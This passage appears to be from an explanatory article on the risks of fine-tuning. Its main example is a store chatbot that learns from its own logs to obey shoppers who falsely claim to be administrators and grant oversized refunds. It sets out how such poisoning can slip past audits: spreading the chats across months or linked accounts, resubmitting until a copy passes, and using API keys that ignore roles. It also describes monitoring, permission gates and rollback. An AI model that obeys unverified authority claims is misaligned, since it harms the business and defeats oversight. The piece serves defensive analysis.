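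This could suit a hospital that doesn't want anyone to read its file, or a business that bought a fine-tuned model from someone else. But the method assumes the affected task is on the auditor's list. For authority claims, someone would need to have listed requests from supposed administrators as a task in advance. The fixed tests have the same difficulty, although a long list of tasks may be easier to write than a list of exact phrases.

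### Repeated rejections, retraining and linked accounts

Every method so far evaluates one job at a time. Suppose the store retrains its copy each month on 200 recent chats, and each month 2 of them contain a false claim to be the manager. If 0.1% of ordinary examples contain such a claim, a file of 200 has about a 1.7% chance of containing two or more. Among 100,000 files, about 1,700 would reach that number by chance, so the provider has little reason to look at the store's. After five months, though, the copy has trained on 10 such chats among 1,000, and the chance of 10 or more among 1,000 ordinary examples is about 1 in 9 million.

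OpenAI's and Microsoft's public fine-tuning guides describe tests of single jobs. Judging by the guides, comparisons across jobs are still only proposals, though either company may be doing this without publishing the details.

| Signal | Documented practice | What a provider could add |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rejections | OpenAI and Azure report the failed categories to the customer, and Azure logs whether the copy is deployable | A count of different files from one customer that fail for the same reason |
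| Retraining of an existing copy | OpenAI accepts an existing copy as a starting point and tests the result | A comparison with the original model, using all the files that went into the copy |
| Linked accounts | OpenAI names coordination across accounts as a risk in the use of its models | A comparison of files from accounts with a common owner or means of payment |
| Use of the copy | OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default | A comparison of the copy's answers with and without authority claims |

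Repeated rejections are a reason for suspicion, but honest customers also resubmit. A customer near the threshold could keep resubmitting until a copy passed by luck. In the invented test with 13 categories, a copy with a 33% chance of passing would have an 87% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. However, the customer in the forum thread failed twice for reasons unrelated to the data, and anyone who follows OpenAI's advice to fix the failed categories and retrain will have a rejection on record. Several different files that fail in the same way are a better reason for suspicion than one file that fails five times.

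Retraining also creates a problem for the auditing agent. Egler's team assumed that the model was harmless before the fine-tuning job and looked only for what the job had changed. That assumption may be wrong if the job starts from an existing fine-tuned copy. Five small changes in a row could each seem minor compared with the previous version, so the provider should compare the latest copy with its original shared model.

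To do that for the training data, the provider also needs the earlier files. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for no more than 30 days. A customer who retrained monthly and deleted each file afterwards would leave very little to compare. The provider could keep a few counts from each file, such as the number of authority claims, without keeping the chats. Azure stores no training data for its evaluations, so it would have to change its practice slightly to keep even these counts.

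Someone who spread the 10 chats across five accounts would produce the same five unremarkable files, and only a comparison between accounts would reveal the total. But a consultant who fine-tunes models for several shops might use one payment card and reuse the same examples. If the provider linked the shops' accounts and treated them as one customer, it could block all of them for one shop's bad data.

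OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning has incidentally reduced this problem. The service is closed to new customers, so a customer whom OpenAI blocks can't open a new account to continue. Since July 2, existing customers can create jobs only if they have used a fine-tuned model within the past 60 days, so OpenAI has recent usage to examine for everyone who can still train. This will soon matter little on OpenAI's platform, because fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o stop running on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last new jobs. On Azure, Microsoft plans to retire deployments of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on March 31, 2027.

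### Watching how people use the copy

Later use can reveal a learned condition that every earlier test missed, because people have to trigger the condition to benefit from it. Suppose the store's chatbot handles 20,000 chats in a month, and in 100 of them the shopper claims to be the manager. The chatbot approves oversized refunds in 30 of those chats and in 20 of the other 19,900. The overall rate is 0.25%, which might not attract attention, but the rate is 30% when the shopper claims to be the manager and about 0.1% otherwise.

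The store could run this comparison itself, since it knows the refund limit and who signed in. A provider would have to infer the limit from the developer message. The provider is better placed to look for claims that get the model to relax the provider's own top-level rules.

OpenAI already focuses on patterns of behaviour by people who misuse its models, rather than on isolated exchanges, according to a threat report that Gizmodo quoted. This is harder with customers who have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the answers after processing a request. Its safety systems used to judge each of these customers' interactions separately.

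OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing to fill that gap. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys the customer holds. Automated systems analyse related interactions together to find risks such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that carries on after someone tells it to stop. If they find one, OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal.

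The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a detection rate or false positive rate, so outsiders can't do the kind of calculation the auditing study allows. The base rate will matter here too, probably more, because a service handles far more conversations than fine-tuning jobs.

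The system examines how customers use models, not the files they train them on. OpenAI lists fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files as ineligible. But customers reach their fine-tuned copies through two eligible services, Responses and Chat Completions, so the system could in principle detect misuse of a copy after deployment. A version for training files could count authority claims across all of a customer's jobs and return a category and a severity, without showing anyone the chats. This would require some assurance that a customer who controls the storage hadn't removed the relevant files first.

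Other arrangements give the provider more access to data and the customer less privacy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic has required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic has since opened a beta version of a monitoring system that lets companies keep their own data. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw Zero Data Retention for particular customers and models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and to have people review the content that its classifiers flag. It must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest businesses but also warns anyone using the models dishonestly.

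## Keeping permission to train apart from permission to use

Checks on a false claim help only if they come between the chat and the next version of the model, and if the person making the claim can't skip them. Both conditions depend on who may read the weights, who may change them, and who may choose the version that answers customers.

### Who may read and who may write

In a well-separated system, each part has only the permissions it needs.

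| Part of the system | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | The live weights and the current chat | Chats, into a holding store |
| Selection and review | The holding store | An approved training file |
| Training | The approved file and an earlier version's weights | A new candidate version |
| Testing | The candidate version | A test report |
| Release | The test report and the list of versions | The setting that names the live version |

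The serving system handles everything users type, but it can't write weights. If θ_v stands for the weights of version v and D for the approved file, the next version is

θ_v₊₁ = Train(θ_v, D)

A shopper's message enters the context immediately, but it can affect the weights only if the review process puts it in D.

A fine-tuning service can also store a customer's changes apart from the original weights. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Azure uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In this method, the training program leaves a large table of weights, W, as it is and learns two much thinner tables, B and A. The customer copy then uses

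W_new = W + B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The training program needs only read access to W, and removing B·A restores the original model exactly. Training just a few numbers can still do harm, since the toy model learned to obey false claims with only two adjustable numbers.

### One false claim, with and without gates

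A shopper tells the store's chatbot that she is the store's administrator. The chatbot gives her a $400 refund, although the limit is $50, and she clicks the thumbs-up.

In a system without gates, a program trains the store's copy every night on all the chats that got a thumbs-up and puts the new weights into service in the morning. Her chat may change the weights only a little, but a copy that accepts slightly more false claims of authority will produce more such chats for the next night's training. Because the program saves the new weights over the old ones, the store has no earlier version to restore when it notices the problem.

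With gates, the same chat has to get through several stages.

| Gate | Effect on the shopper's chat | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only serving | The next shopper gets the same model as before | She still gets her $400, because the answer depended on her context |
| Holding store | The chat waits, along with the refund limit and a record that she never signed in | Storage alone doesn't check anything |
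| Selection and review | A program sees that the refund broke the limit and drops the chat | Favours for which the store has no written limit |
| Restricted training | Nobody can add her chat to the file after the review | Anything the reviewers approved |
| Testing | If her chat did reach training, paired questions with and without a claim could reveal the effect | Claims to a role that nobody thought to test |
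| Release | A second person has to approve the new version, which first serves a small share of chats | Behaviour too rare to appear in that share |

The holding store is much more useful if it keeps the sign-in record as well as the chat text. Without that record, a reviewer reading the chat a month later has no more information about the shopper than the chatbot had. Reviewers who read only a sample of the chats could also miss the few that contain false claims, just as an auditor who reads only part of a training file could.

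A trial release has a similar weakness. The store in the earlier example handled 20,000 chats a month, and in 100 of them the user claimed to be the manager. A new version that served 5% of the chats for a month would receive about five such claims. If it granted 30% of them, the chance of at least one wrongful refund would be 83%. But one bad refund in 1,000 chats would look normal unless the store counted the chats with manager claims separately.

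Several gates work best when they rely on different evidence. Suppose three gates each miss half of all false claims. If their misses are independent, 12.5% of the claims get through. Now suppose that all three use the same list of phrases, and 30% of the claims use wording that isn't on it. Each gate still misses half overall, but the share that gets through all three is

0.3 + 0.7 × (0.2/0.7)³ ≈ 31.6%

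Adding more gates of this kind could never bring the figure below 30%, but checking sign-in records could, because that check doesn't depend on what the shopper wrote.

### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model after a bad one gets through. It requires saved weights and a record of which files trained each version. If the store's version 5 learned to accept false claims and versions 6 to 8 each started from the one before, all four may be affected. The store can return to version 4 and lose what the chatbot has since learned, or retrain version 4 on cleaned files.

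How many earlier versions to keep depends on how long a problem might go unnoticed. If a company releases a version every T days and keeps K earlier ones, it deletes the last clean version K × T days after releasing the bad one. With monthly releases and three earlier versions, the store has about three months to notice. A company that also kept three but released every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would have 15 hours.

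Azure saves a checkpoint, a complete working version of the model, at the end of each epoch, and customers can deploy the three most recent when a job finishes. Checkpoints help if the last epoch made the model worse. They don't help much against false claims in the file, because every checkpoint has been trained on the whole file at least once. The store would have to go back to the model from an earlier job. Microsoft says customers can store fine-tuned models for free until they need them. Azure deletes a deployment that nobody has used for 15 days, but it keeps the model, which the customer can deploy again.

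### Azure's separate roles for training and deployment

Azure lets customers separate these permissions but doesn't require it. Microsoft's overview of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, describes a control plane, where people manage resources, and a data plane, where they work with models and data. Training a model is a data-plane permission, while deploying it is a control-plane one. As a result, according to Microsoft's fine-tuning guide, people with the Foundry User role may train models, but only owners may deploy them.

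| Role | Train a model | Deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry User | Yes | No |
| Foundry Account Owner | No | Yes |
| Foundry Owner | Yes | Yes |

The store could make its programmer a Foundry User and its operations manager a Foundry Account Owner. The programmer could then train a copy of the model on the month's chats, but shoppers wouldn't use it until the manager deployed it. Azure has a separate set of roles for direct access to its AI services, including one for people who only use models. Microsoft says they can send requests to a deployed model but can't upload training data or create a fine-tuned model.

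A store can lose this separation in several ways. Microsoft notes that account owners can assign themselves the Foundry User role, and it advises businesses that don't need separate permissions to make everyone a Foundry Owner. A small store might well do that. The roles also apply only to people who sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, while an API key gives full access regardless of role. A Foundry Owner can also turn on automatic deployment for OpenAI models, which puts a copy into service as soon as its training succeeds. Azure still runs its own safety test, but nobody at the store has to look at the copy first.

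Even a careful manager may be checking numbers that don't reveal the problem. Azure's job page shows the loss and the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, both for the training file and for a separate validation file. If the store drew both files from the same logs, both would contain chats in which an impostor got a refund, and a copy of the model that had learned to grant such refunds would score better.

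*Enterprise Best Practices for Fine-Tuning Azure OpenAI Models* (jakeatmsft, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, recommends separating the resources as well as the people. A central "hub" does all the training. Data scientists can't log in to it, and submit their files through an automated pipeline. Models that meet the acceptance criteria move to "spokes", first for development, then testing, and finally production. Azure supports such moves between regions, subscriptions and even tenants (the separate directories that organisations have on Azure), but the person who deploys the model needs access to both the source and the destination. *Access Governance Blueprint for AI Landing Zone* (Shukla, 2025) divides the work further, with separate responsibilities for building, deploying, operating and securing a system.

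This is advice to large businesses, and Azure doesn't enforce it. The suggested acceptance criteria are model evaluation, accuracy thresholds and compliance checks, so the store would have to add its own test for false claims of authority.

### What isolating a customer copy protects

Isolation keeps one customer's training from changing the models other customers use. In *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the Model Catalog*, Microsoft promises that a model fine-tuned through Azure's model catalogue is "available exclusively for your use". The customer can delete the fine-tuned copy at any time but can't download it. If a store's fine-tuned copy learns to obey false administrators, a hospital using the same base model is unaffected.

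The store's own shoppers and money are still at risk. Isolation also doesn't stop a business that wants a harmful model, because the business decides who holds each role. One person can write the training file, run the job, approve the result and use it. Separating the roles therefore doesn't protect the provider from the business, though it does protect the business from careless or dishonest employees and from false claims in its logs.

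Because the copy can't leave the provider's servers, the provider can still test it before deployment, add a secret prompt to each request, watch for misuse and shut the copy down. The provider could do none of this once a customer had downloaded the weights.

Because models can also be moved between tenants, the organisation using a copy may not be the one that trained it. A consultant could train a copy and deploy it for a shop. The shop would then have exclusive use of a model whose training file it had never seen, so it would need to ask for the file or run its own tests.

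### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It says thousands of organisations have used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is now closing the service in steps, which it lists on its deprecations page.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
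| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer create jobs |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with the copies made from them |

In an email to developers, OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same explanation for the decision. The explanation concerns cost and demand, and OpenAI's timeline doesn't give safety as a reason either. The closure will remove one route for training on false claims, but that seems to be a side effect.

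Some customers still see a need for the service. One described using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters, in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, because prompts and retrieved documents didn't produce a consistent personality. Another asked in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* whether the money spent on training would be wasted.

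Someone replying in the second thread predicted six months' notice before GPT-4.1 shut down. OpenAI gave three, announcing the January date on October 14. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and it doesn't explain the shorter period on the page. OpenAI does say there that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

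After January 6, customers will be able to use their copies but not train them. This separates the two permissions very strictly, though for copies of GPT-4.1 the separation will last only eight days. If a store discovers on January 7 that its copy obeys people who falsely claim to be administrators, it won't be able to fix the problem by retraining. It will have to return to an earlier copy or the base model, or change the instructions in the prompt.

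### Where customers can still train models

Azure leaves a longer gap between the end of training and the end of use. According to davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, customers can fine-tune the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini until the base model retires, then run their fine-tuned copies for another year. Azure also offers fine-tuning for GPT-5 in private preview and for several open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, in public preview.

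Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud AI platform, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent.

Another option is Tinker, a service from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines for training open-weight models. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* explains that Thinking Machines runs the hardware while customers write the training procedure in Python. Customers can switch from a small model to one as large as Qwen-235B-A22B by changing one piece of text in their code. Tinker launched in private beta, with early users at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research. People with their own processors can download an open-weight model and train it without any provider.

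### The dispute over access to fine-tuning

Policy debates about AI often distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, whose weights stay on the provider's servers. Peter Henderson and six colleagues, who ran the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, challenge that distinction in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). They argue that fine-tuning access brings the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones, because customers can remove the safeguards without direct access to the weights.

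Henderson's team conclude that developers should invest more in preventing the loss of safety during fine-tuning. They think policymakers should focus on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks, rather than on whether a model is open or closed. They also warn that no existing defence is guaranteed to prevent harmful customisation.

It's reasonable to call the open and closed models closer, but not equal. The experiments found that refusals disappear about as easily from one as from the other in two models of 2023, but didn't test what a provider can do afterwards. OpenAI can end its service and shut down the copies, while Meta can't recall the copies of Llama-2 that people have downloaded.

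One argument against strict limits is that customisation is valuable. Fine-tuning can shorten prompts and let a smaller, faster model do the work of a larger one. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* argues that businesses need models that follow their policies consistently, and that prompts and retrieved documents don't change a model's behaviour the way training does. But according to OpenAI's email, prompting has become good enough for most customers. If so, limits on fine-tuning would do less harm. Both companies have a commercial interest in their answer, and the customer with the fictional characters shows that needs differ.

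Opponents of strict limits can also argue that someone OpenAI turns away for wanting a harmful model can train an open-weight model instead, either at home or through a service like Tinker. The limit would then mainly hurt honest customers.

The usual reply is that the best closed models are more capable than open ones, so someone who has to switch can do less damage. Let N be the number of people who would misuse fine-tuning. Write h_c for the average harm each would do with a closed model, h_o for the harm with an open one, and s for the share who would switch if they lost access. A ban then prevents

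N · (h_c − s·h_o)

If there are 100 such people, with h_c at 10 units of harm, h_o at 6 and s at 70%, the ban prevents 580 of 1,000 units. If open models are just as capable, so that h_o is also 10, it prevents 300. If everyone also switches, it prevents none. A full comparison would subtract what honest customers lose. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the formula shows that the argument depends on both the capability gap and how many people would switch.

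How much harm limits on fine-tuning prevent depends on how much more capable the closed models that customers can train are than open models. Those closed models are often not the newest. OpenAI's service offered versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and more recent open models may well be as capable, so closing fine-tuning access to an old model probably prevents little harm. The case for limits is much stronger for a provider's best model. A provider could let everyone fine-tune its older models and reserve the newest for customers it has checked.

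Open-weight models are also useless to some people who make false claims. Someone who wants help with malware can train any capable model, but the shopper who wants $400 needs the store's chatbot, because a private copy of Qwen can't send her the store's money. She has to get her claim into the store's training data. If the store moves its chatbot to an open-weight model on its own servers, it will have to build all the permission checks itself.
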